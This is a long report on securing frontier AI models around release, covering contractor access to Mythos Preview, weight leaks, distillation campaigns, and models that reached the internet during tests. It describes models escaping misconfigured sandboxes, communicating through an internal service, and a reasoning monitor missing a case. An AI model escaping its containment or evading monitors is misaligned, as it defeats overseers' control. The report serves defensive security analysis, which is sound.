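Anthropic named its buildings as one of six routes to the weights, but the public knows much more about its logins and network limits than about its physical security. The large cloud companies publish general descriptions of the guards, fences and cameras across their data centres, but these don't show how well a particular building protects a particular developer's model.

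Some of this secrecy is sensible. Publishing a guard's timetable would mainly help intruders, whereas an egress limit still works when a thief knows about it. But a developer could publish some figures without helping anyone break in, such as how many companies keep its weights in their buildings, what share of those buildings an independent auditor visited in the past year, and how many physical intrusions the developer recorded.

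## Protecting a model before its release

Fences and access lists protect the buildings where a developer keeps a model. Before a launch, though, the developer has to let outsiders use the model, often from buildings the developer doesn't control and through accounts that other companies manage.

### Why the weeks before launch are exposed

A model is worth most to a thief around its launch. While it is still in development, it may not have completed its safety training, as OpenAI points out in *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026).

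Developers also deliberately make versions without safeguards. Testers learn little about whether a model could write malicious software if it refuses to try. Anthropic therefore gives models with reduced safeguards to its cybersecurity evaluators and to some early-access partners who do defensive work. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of internal models, lists several other kinds, including models trained to cheat or deceive so that researchers can study the behaviour, and models fine-tuned on dangerous material to find out how much harm someone could do by misusing them. A small research project may create such a version without anyone formally assessing how dangerous it is.

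Far more people can use a model than the 20 whom RAND would let copy its weights at SL3. About 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outside vendors vetted these people. Anthropic concluded that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, and that its February risk report had not considered the platforms as a source of risk.

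### Mythos Preview in March and April 2026

The first of Anthropic's two separate failures with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, revealed that the model existed. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a wrong setting in the software Anthropic uses to prepare and publish web pages made information about the model public earlier than intended in March 2026. *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos* (Scorah and Petras, 2026) credits the magazine Fortune with the first report. Later that month, Anthropic also accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool.

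The March leak did not give anyone access to the model, but it alerted potential attackers that there was a new model to look for. Draft announcements are hard to protect because they are stored in a system built for publishing. A developer can at least keep drafts private by default and leave out technical details until just before publication.

Some outsiders were probably using the model by then or soon afterwards. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a critical forum post, cites Anthropic's statement that it deployed the model internally and then gave it to a small set of customers through a research programme. Several launch partners also wrote testimonials for the announcement, and they could hardly have done so without trying the model.

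Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, together with Project Glasswing, a programme to secure critical software. It withheld the model from general release because of its offensive abilities, as The Next Web reported. About 40 companies, including Microsoft and Apple, got access, according to Fortune (2026).

The second failure became public on 21 April, when Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement. SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed the details. An unnamed person said the group had used the model regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity, and supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. An employee of an Anthropic contractor appeared to have helped. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had no indication that the activity had gone further.

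Anthropic gave its own account in the *Risk Report* of 14 August. After an outside tip in April, it discovered that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a secret code that lets software send requests to a model. They used the key to access models outside their assigned work. This route was open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. It says nobody reached model weights or customer data, or breached its core networks.

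The two accounts probably describe the same events. Both involve a vendor's environment, and the two weeks between 7 April and Bloomberg's report match Anthropic's estimate of how long Mythos Preview was exposed. They differ on who was involved. Bloomberg's source described a forum group helped by a contractor's employee, while Anthropic described only contractors. The contractors may have belonged to the forum or shared the key with its members, but neither account confirms either possibility.

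Fortune, citing Bloomberg, wrote on 23 April that the group still had access. This is consistent with Anthropic's 90-minute response time if Bloomberg's information was already slightly out of date, because Anthropic counts only from when it found out. That response was fast, but the model had already been reachable for about two weeks, and an outsider noticed before Anthropic did.

The claim that no weights leaked rests on Anthropic's own investigation. It is plausible, since an API key lets its holder send questions and receive answers but doesn't give access to the stored weights. Anthropic's account also suggests how the group could have got in on the first day. If the route was open for several weeks but gave access to Mythos Preview for only two, the contractors may already have had a working key when the new model arrived. A developer can prevent this by blocking existing keys from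 each new model until someone grants them access.

### Lending access and lending a copy

Earlier leaks of early-access models were harder to undo because the recipients had the weights themselves. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers for non-commercial research, reviewing applications case by case. About a week later, someone posted the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and Meta couldn't get them back once strangers had downloaded them.

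In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed version of an older Mistral model, which an employee of an early-access customer had leaked. The copy had a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a leak to its source. A watermark may discourage recipients from sharing a model's files, but it doesn't prevent other people from using the files once they have leaked.

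With API access, the developer can record every request, limit how many a partner sends and cancel a key in minutes, which is why Anthropic could end the April access quickly. An intruder may still keep the answers and use them for distillation, but the damage stops growing once the key is cancelled. If the intruder has copied the model file, the damage can keep growing because the developer can't cut off access to the copy.

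Separate keys for each partner make a leak easier to trace and let the developer cut off one partner without disrupting the rest. A key that works only from the partner's own network is less useful to someone who steals it. Neither measure would stop a partner's employee from misusing access through the partner's normal equipment, so the developer still has to watch for unusual use.

Some evaluators may want to go beyond the model's answers and examine its internal calculations, or train it further to reveal hidden abilities. The developer can meet many of these needs by running the evaluator's code on its own machines and sending back only the results. This is slower and requires the evaluator to trust the developer's setup, which is a drawback for a test meant to be independent. But it is much less risky than sending out the model's weights in a file that anyone can copy.

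### Models that reached outside systems during tests

API access keeps the weights in one place, but it doesn't control what the model does when a tester connects it to a computer. In mid-2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models under test had reached outside systems.

The OpenAI incident involved an internal research model that the company did not plan to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed Japanese news account, traces the containment failure to an internal service that the isolated test machines were allowed to use. The models communicated with each other through it and reached the internet. OpenAI began to treat the matter as a security incident on 5 July, a day after the service became unstable and stopped. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, have published their own reports on the incident.

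The isolation failed at a connection that somebody had approved. OpenAI could have caught the problem earlier, but nobody recognised what the first warning meant. In a letter to Anthropic that draws on OpenAI's published report, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, says that a team at OpenAI had seen unauthorised communication between the models in late May but did not escalate it.

Anthropic began checking its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It searched about 141,000 transcripts of test runs and found the three cases it reported on 30 July. Anthropic explained in a later assessment that this search had missed some transcripts and that it found a fourth case, from January, in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. The review found no other cases as serious.

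All four cases took place in misconfigured environments built by the same outside partner. The earliest had gone unnoticed for about seven months. In September, when the earliest case then known was from April, Casar argued that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This criticism is hard to dismiss because Anthropic's monitor at the time checked 0.2 per cent of exchanges in the category where the incidents occurred, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

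Casar also asked how often in the past year an internal Anthropic model had acted outside its authorised container, and said the company had not answered. Anthropic has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, in which employees may share confidential information and METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

### How Anthropic changed its tests

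In early April, before these cases came to light, Anthropic began a company-wide effort that temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Among other changes, it cut the number of accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic acknowledged in its 31 August statement that this work had not covered evaluations, especially those run by outside parties.

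The company concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own, while it added more layers. An automated classifier now monitors for a model that probes the edges of its environment or unexpectedly finds an internet connection. The classifier blocks the model's action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest cybersecurity tests into stronger isolation and paused some training environments for several weeks.

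Outside testers who use models with reduced cyber safeguards now have to commit to a set of rules:

- The test environment has no internet access by default, and its only outside connection is to the model's API.
- The tester keeps the API keys outside the environment and checks the isolation before every evaluation.
- The model first tries to escape from the environment under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.
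- The tester confirms that the exercise has a solution, because a model facing an impossible task may look for other ways to complete it.
- A monitor follows the run and stops it if the model goes outside the permitted scope.

Another rule is that testers should tell the model not to access the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access. In the four cases, the testers had falsely told the model that it had no connection. A model told this may treat a real website as part of the exercise. An instruction not to access the internet still applies if the isolation fails.

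Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the three July cases. The live filters reliably did. A separate monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning afterward, would have missed the case involving Claude Mythos 5, because that reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. This is a good reason to monitor network traffic as well, since a record of a connection to an outside machine doesn't depend on how the model explains it.

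These measures work only if testers follow them. A small evaluation firm may have fewer engineers than the developer whose model it is testing, and each new rule makes an independent test more expensive. Anthropic could reduce this cost by supplying a ready-made testing environment, though the evaluator would then depend on Anthropic's software as well as its model.

Incidents of this kind can also happen without a wrong setting. In a separate incident in July, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions on real systems. Evaluators can't rely on isolation when a test requires a connection. Anthropic says it will work with them in such cases to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

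### Offline training and a central halt

OpenAI first responded to its July incident by slowing model development. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from 18 August, linked the incident to early evidence that OpenAI's coming Astra model might reach the company's highest category of cyber ability. OpenAI had imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, for the latest model it planned to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tightened network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

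The isolation failed again on 20 September. An agent on a training task that involved searching used a gap in the environment's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to OpenAI's report, as cited by 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added blocks in two independent layers.

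OpenAI described the resulting system in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, inside three barriers. A sandbox limits what the model may do, a virtual machine separates the work from the physical computer it runs on, and a network boundary cuts the cluster off from the internet. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the system automatically stops the job and calls the security team.

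OpenAI also has its strongest models attack these barriers. It reports that they have found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should be isolated. It is better for OpenAI to find such gaps in a planned exercise than in a training run. But the findings also show that a barrier that seems secure can still fail against a more capable model, so OpenAI will have to repeat the exercise with each new generation.

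The other main change is a central system called Control Room, which OpenAI announced on 9 November. It can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. The remaining delay occurs because machines briefly cache an earlier permission to run, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If a fault or an attacker disables Control Room, the frontier research models stop too, which interrupts research but prevents the models from running without a way to stop them.

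The 35 seconds are counted from the order to stop. In September, the main delay came after people had begun looking at the evidence, and a faster switch doesn't reduce the time they spend deciding whether to use it. The automatic stop makes that decision unnecessary when a model clearly reaches the internet. In less obvious cases, OpenAI still needs someone who is awake, understands the alert and has the authority to interrupt an expensive training run.

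Isolation is the main protection only in the first of OpenAI's three stages.

| Stage | Where people use the model | Protections that OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | In employees' everyday work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | By individuals and organisations outside | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

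Alignment here means training a model to behave as its developers intend. OpenAI concedes that research has not yet advanced far enough for it to rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during training. When employees start using the model for work, it gains access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and parts of its infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk.

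Before that step, the model has to pass a safety review of its behaviour and of how easily people can monitor it. OpenAI then applies the same filters against cyber and biological misuse that it uses for the public, and monitors everything its frontier models produce, looking especially for attempts to send confidential data outside. Employees who use its coding tool Codex generally have to use an automatic reviewer, which sends risky actions back to them for a decision.

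This order makes sense if the tests are good, because OpenAI knows much more about a model at the end of research than at the beginning. But it also removes the strongest protections before most outsiders have examined the model. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, OpenAI argued for adding an earlier check that would require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

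### Limited release as a security measure

Between internal use and a public launch, a developer can offer a model to a small group of approved users. In Project Glasswing, for example, participants could use Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in important software before similar abilities became widely available. The programme found 10,000 critical flaws in a month, according to The Next Web. Each flaw remains a danger until someone repairs it and users install the repair.

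A limited release also makes monitoring easier, since the developer knows who each customer is and what they are supposed to be doing. But the number of companies can understate how many people have access. If each of 40 companies gave access to 50 employees, 2,000 people would have it, in addition to the contractors who had the model for other reasons. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of the software firm Contrast Security, told Fortune that it was no surprise the model had leaked so quickly.

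Anthropic then separated its public product from its restricted one, using what it describes as two configurations of the same model. Claude Fable 5 has broader filters and is open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 is available by invitation. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic held back a general release until the filters for Fable 5 were ready.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so a thief who copied Fable 5's files would also have Mythos 5. Anthropic therefore has to guard the public model's weights as strictly as the restricted model's, on every server that runs them. The two products differ in their filters and account permissions, which a developer can change quickly. This helps when a filter needs tightening, but a mistake can also remove the filters. Anthropic had already had this problem when a setting switched off its biological filters for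 data-labelling vendors for eleven months.

OpenAI uses a related approach for security specialists. It trained GPT-5.4 Cyber to have additional cyber abilities and fewer restrictions, trained GPT-5.5 Cyber mainly to be more permissive, and offered both to vetted defenders. Because a separately trained version has its own weights, the developer can keep them on fewer machines than the public model's weights, but it also has another set of files to track and protect.

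Restricting access may also increase the incentive to steal a model's weights. According to the commentary on the August report, Anthropic reasons that stricter customer checks and defences against distillation make theft more attractive by comparison. A limited release that works well against misuse therefore needs stronger weight security. Its protection is also temporary, because other companies' models will eventually have the same abilities. Its main value is the time it gives defenders to prepare.

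### Guarding internal models more strictly

Developers usually strengthen protections as a model approaches public release. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that a company should instead identify every internal model that poses more risk than its leading public one and give these models stricter security by default. That security should at least defend against OC4 attacks, which are the standard operations of leading state agencies. The essay puts current practice at roughly SL3.

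The company would first need a complete inventory of its models, including variants that researchers make for a single project. An automated process would then select the models that need a full assessment, based on what they can do, which internal systems they can reach, and what would happen if someone stole or corrupted them. The essay also discusses what the model itself might do as an insider. If a company uses AI to select the models, it has to consider that one model might cover for another.

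Anthropic's "Model 2" is the sort of model the proposal is meant to cover. Axios reported that it appears to be more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic has no plans to release it. It scores about 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on the company's internal capability index, though with a wide margin of error, and Anthropic has not run its full set of pre-release tests on it. Models that are never released can therefore go without the tests that would show how much protection they need.

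OpenAI's rules already reflect part of this argument. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI has identified Astra as the first model at that level. *Closing the AI Security Gap* objects that the rule leaves out models that are riskier than OpenAI's public model but still below the threshold, and models that nobody has evaluated. It also finds few details of the extra security the rule would require.

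I think the proposal is strongest for models like Model 2, which can do things that no public model can, and for models with access to training systems or source code. It is less convincing for a version of a public model from which researchers have removed the safety training. Someone who steals the public model's weights can remove that training too, so strictly protecting the variant does little against theft unless the original is equally well guarded. Strict rules can still prevent misuse by employees, who might otherwise use the variant without having to steal it.

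These restrictions mostly burden researchers. Developers build internal models partly to speed up their own work, and a model helps much less with that if only a few people can use it, on an isolated network. The essay recommends asking staff what they need before designing the controls, and trying the stricter system on a few models before extending it to the whole company. A company could start with models that need no connection to everyday tools, such as those trained to misbehave for research, because isolating them would disrupt the least work.

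## Security on launch day and in the first weeks

Unlike a limited preview, a public launch may have a date that the company advertises in advance, as it must for a conference with an audience, which gives attackers time to prepare. Attacks are also harder to spot in the traffic that follows, because the security team doesn't yet know what normal use of the new model looks like. Fraudsters can exploit the launch with fake websites, since people searching for a new product may not know its real web address.

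Publicity also attracts people who look for security mistakes, and the first person to find one may not report it to the developer. In January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released its R1 model, the security firm Wiz announced that it had found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' conversations and secret keys. DeepSeek closed off access after Wiz told it about the problem.

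### Floods of requests

In a denial-of-service attack, someone sends a service so much traffic that real users can't get through. A distributed attack (DDoS) comes from many machines at once, so blocking one address achieves little. The machines are often ordinary computers and home devices that criminals have taken over.

Some floods fill the network connection with junk data, which large network companies can usually recognise and discard before it reaches the developer. Floods of valid-looking requests are harder to filter, and they hurt AI services more than most websites because each answer takes up time on expensive accelerators.

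Ordinary demand can look much like an automated flood on a graph. Real users tend to send varied requests and give up when the service is slow, while a flood often repeats the same requests and continues despite the delays. But a company testing a new model for its own product may also send thousands of nearly identical requests, so a strict filter can block legitimate customers in the week they are deciding whether to buy.

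In November 2023, OpenAI had trouble telling launch demand from an attack. On 6 November it announced GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT, at its first developer conference. Two days later, ChatGPT and the API went down for more than an hour. Sam Altman said that demand for the new features had far exceeded expectations and warned of more instability. That evening, OpenAI wrote on its status page that the continuing outages were due to an abnormal traffic pattern resembling a DDoS attack. A group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility, and in October 2024 US prosecutors charged two Sudanese brothers with running the group.

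Both explanations may be right, since a service already near its limit is easier to overwhelm. The following week, Altman paused new subscriptions to the paid version of ChatGPT because of demand alone.

DeepSeek took a similar step on 27 January 2025, when its app reached the top of Apple's US download chart. It limited new registrations, blaming "large-scale malicious attacks", but let existing users log in. Its notice gave no traffic figures, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the load came from attackers rather than curious people.

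Closing registration helps in either case because it keeps people from getting around per-account rate limits by opening more accounts. If each account may send 20 requests a minute, someone with 100 accounts can send 2,000 a minute, which a large service can easily handle, but someone with 50,000 accounts can send a million. But closing registration also meant that DeepSeek turned away new customers on the day when interest was highest.

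Staged access is a gentler way to slow growth. The developer gives a new model or feature to some customers first and admits more as it sees how the system handles the load. OpenAI had planned to give GPTs to all subscribers on the day of its 2023 conference, but held them back when the load was too high. When load is high, a developer can also shorten answers or move some users to a smaller model.

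Export controls can interrupt a launch even without a flood of traffic. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were released on 9 June 2026, became unavailable following US export controls, and returned on 1 July. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, had prompted the controls, and that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocked it in over 99 per cent of cases. Spare servers and traffic filters don't prevent this kind of interruption, so a business that builds on a model in the first weeks after release needs another model to fall back on.

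### False announcements and downloads

People expect surprises from AI companies, which makes a false announcement easier to believe. In September 2024 someone took over the OpenAI Newsroom account on X and advertised a cryptocurrency token supposedly issued by OpenAI. The post linked to a site that imitated OpenAI's. Scammers had already used the accounts of several OpenAI employees in the same way, including Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer.

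A company can protect its social media accounts with the hardware keys it uses for its internal systems, and let only a few people post. It should also protect senior staff's personal accounts, because the public treats those as official too. If the company publishes every real announcement on its own website, journalists and customers can check suspicious posts there.

Other fraudsters disguise malware as AI software. In 2024 the security firm Bitdefender described Facebook pages that imitated AI products and advertised downloads containing password-stealing programs. One page posing as the image generator Midjourney had 1.2 million followers. Some ads offered "ChatGPT 5" and OpenAI's video generator Sora, neither of which the public could use at the time.

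Programmers are a more valuable target because their computers often hold credentials for company systems. On the day Wiz announced its discovery, someone uploaded two packages with names resembling DeepSeek's to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. They posed as tools for using DeepSeek's models but collected credentials from the user's machine. PyPI's administrators removed the packages after the security firm Positive Technologies reported them, but users had already downloaded them more than 200 times.

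Signing software helps against these fakes, because the user's computer warns if an app's signature is missing or belongs to an unknown publisher. But a fraudster can sign a program under another name, so the user still has to check who the publisher is. The check is simpler for closed models, because any weights offered for download are either fake or stolen.

The developer usually has to persuade a web host, a domain registrar or an advertising platform to act against a false site, and many victims may visit it in the meantime. Registering likely addresses and package names in advance denies impostors some of the most convincing names. But new website certificates appear in public logs, where an unfamiliar name can reveal a model before its launch.

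### Announcement events

A live audience brings the risk of disruption, sometimes by people who are authorized to be in the building. At Microsoft's fiftieth-anniversary event in April 2025, an employee interrupted Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI business, during a presentation of the Copilot assistant, to protest against the company's work with the Israeli military. A second employee interrupted a later session, and Microsoft dismissed both. In May, another employee interrupted chief executive Satya Nadella at the start of Microsoft's annual developer conference in Seattle.

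Another protest at that conference led to a leak. Two former employees interrupted a session on AI security, and when it resumed, Neta Haiby, Microsoft's head of security for AI, accidentally showed the audience internal messages about Walmart's plans to use Microsoft's AI products. Presenters can prevent such leaks by using a computer that holds only the presentation and has no access to staff messages.

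In November 2025 an investigator for the San Francisco public defender got onto a stage in the city while Altman was speaking and tried to serve him with a subpoena. The case concerned activists who had blocked OpenAI's offices. The investigator meant no harm, but an attacker might have come equally close. Venue staff therefore need to control access to the stage as well as to the building.

Companies can avoid most of these risks by announcing a model online, but they lose the audience's reaction and the chance to meet customers. They also still need someone to watch for fake streams and posts during the announcement.

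### Copying a model through its answers

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes distillation as training a smaller "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher" model. The student can acquire many of the teacher's abilities without receiving its weights.

Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over companies that distill a competitor's model against its terms of use, often through accounts opened under false identities. A launch gives these companies access to the competitor's newest model, and their requests are harder to spot while thousands of legitimate developers are running large tests.

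Collecting a leading model's answers to train a copy costs a tiny fraction of what it takes to develop such a model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives a launch price of $50 per million output tokens, so a billion tokens of Fable 5's answers would cost $50,000. The copier still has to pay to train the student model, and the answers are useful only if that model is already fairly capable.

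Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a limit on each account would have done little to stop them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports much larger volumes.

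| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Rough daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

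The daily averages are Anthropic's totals divided by the number of days, counting May to July as 92. DeepSeek's daily average is well above Moonshot's, although its total is smaller. Anthropic says it attributes the campaigns to these companies with high confidence, but it competes with them, and outsiders can't check the figures without its account records.

Some of the traffic came from real customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded their own users' requests to Claude, showed the users Claude's answers and kept the exchanges for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days. Genuine questions from many different people are probably harder to recognise as distillation than machine-generated questions. The forwarding also exposed confidential material, including live passwords, to a company the users didn't know was involved.

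Blocking accounts doesn't stop a company from using transcripts that others have already collected. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, which had obtained them from intermediary apps and services.

### The American advisory and the Chinese replies

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The models included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* says the advisory lists which models each company targeted.

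In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that the campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. This is a much stronger claim than that the companies used distillation, and other accounts differ. In November, Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

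Chinese officials had rejected similar accusations before the advisory. In April, when the White House accused Chinese entities of industrial-scale campaigns, China's embassy in Washington called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. TechRadar reported that the embassy has also said Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property. In July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with American officials.

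They are right that distillation is standard, and Anthropic says the same about distilling one's own models. But that doesn't answer the accusation of using false identities and stolen credentials, which would be wrong whatever the accounts were for. The April memo also promised American companies intelligence about the campaigns and help with defences, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). This could help because an operator that one company bans can move to another, and no single company sees the whole pattern.

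### Anthropic's defences at the Fable 5 launch

Anthropic tries to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them much less useful to customers. Distillers, who train their own models on another model's outputs, especially want the reasoning the model writes before and between its actions, because a student model can learn more from that reasoning than from an answer alone.

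Fable 5 launched with two protections for the text Claude writes while working. Customers see only a summary of Claude's reasoning before an answer, which has been the default since Claude Opus 4. The newer protection covers the notes Claude writes between tool calls. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, replaces any note of 50 to 500 tokens with a shorter paraphrase.

To test the protections, Anthropic trained other models on Claude transcripts and measured how much those models improved. It counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects about 10,000 or more transcripts and gains a real improvement in areas such as coding, hacking or biology. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the protections clearly reduced gains in coding and hacking, but results in biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts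 to get around them.

For a few days after launch, a bug limited the newer protection on one of the routes customers use to reach Fable 5. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign against Anthropic's Opus models ran at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 10,000 every five minutes. A few days would be ample time for a campaign of that size, even if each transcript contains many exchanges. Developers could test such protections on every route to the model before opening it, since copiers are most likely to be waiting in the first days.

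### What Anthropic has added since

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated from early evidence that distillers were harvesting around 90 to 99 per cent less data. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) made clear that this figure refers to the number of reasoning tokens extracted. It therefore leaves out final answers, which still have some training value, and presumably any extraction that Anthropic hasn't noticed.

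*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news account by 许 (2026), reports that a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 per cent. Releasing only summaries clearly makes distillation less effective, but 71.8 per cent is still a high score, and how much of it came from Claude depends on how good the student was beforehand.

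Anthropic has added three layers of defence. First, for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, API accounts created after 31 August can't edit the earlier part of a conversation on which Claude's reasoning depends. Second, a two-stage classifier looks for attempts to extract the reasoning and blocks those it finds. Third, to discourage repeated attempts, Anthropic lowers usage limits for accounts that keep trying, and since 24 September it has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

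These safeguards also hurt some honest customers. The classifier wrongly blocks fewer than one request in 1,000, but a business sending a million requests a day could still have several hundred blocked and be charged for them. Some developers have had to rewrite software that edited earlier messages for ordinary reasons. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic. An AI company short of money might be slower to turn away paying customers.

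Anthropic got the balance wrong with a related safeguard at the Fable 5 launch. Users could see when the distillation defences acted, but the company had planned to weaken Claude's help with developing rival frontier models without telling the user. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Two days after the launch, following an outcry, it apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible (Willison, 2026). A hidden defence gives a copier less to learn from, but an honest researcher cannot tell a deliberately poor answer from a real limit of the model.

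Strong defences on one model may send copiers to other models. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities but gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, because they judged the safeguards there weaker.

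## Company policies and laws that set security conditions for release

Since 2023, several developers have published policies that base a model's security requirements on its abilities, so that they don't have to decide those requirements in the rush before a launch. Laws in Europe and the United States have begun to build on these policies, but most of these laws let the developer choose the level of security.

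### Testing a model against a threshold

The policies work in the same basic way. A developer names an ability that would make a stolen or misused model much more dangerous, such as helping people make biological weapons, and sets a threshold for it. The developer then tests new models and judges whether they have crossed it. If a model has, the developer must reach a stated level of security before using or releasing it.

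Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), for example, fixed many of the steps in advance. It required Anthropic to run full tests when a model reached four times the "effective compute" of the last fully tested model, or after six months of smaller improvements. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with gains from better algorithms. The testers used versions without safety training, since a thief could remove that training.

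One threshold, CBRN-3, was the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was well below this threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it and apply the ASL-3 Security Standard. Anthropic applied the standard to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model was over the threshold, although it had not established that it was.

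The condition covered storage as well as release, so it also applied to unreleased models. If Anthropic couldn't meet the standard in time, it could use an interim measure, such as keeping the weights on a small isolated network. It promised to delete the weights if the interim measure proved inadequate.

The company that wants to release the model also chooses the tests and interprets the results, which is an obvious weakness. Under version 2.2, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, made the final decision. Before going ahead, they had to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees parts of Anthropic's governance.

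### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Its policy page, updated on 2 December, lists version 3.4, in force since July, as current (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework use the same mechanism with different thresholds. The table describes the second version of OpenAI's framework and the third version of Google DeepMind's.

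| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | "High" and "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research |
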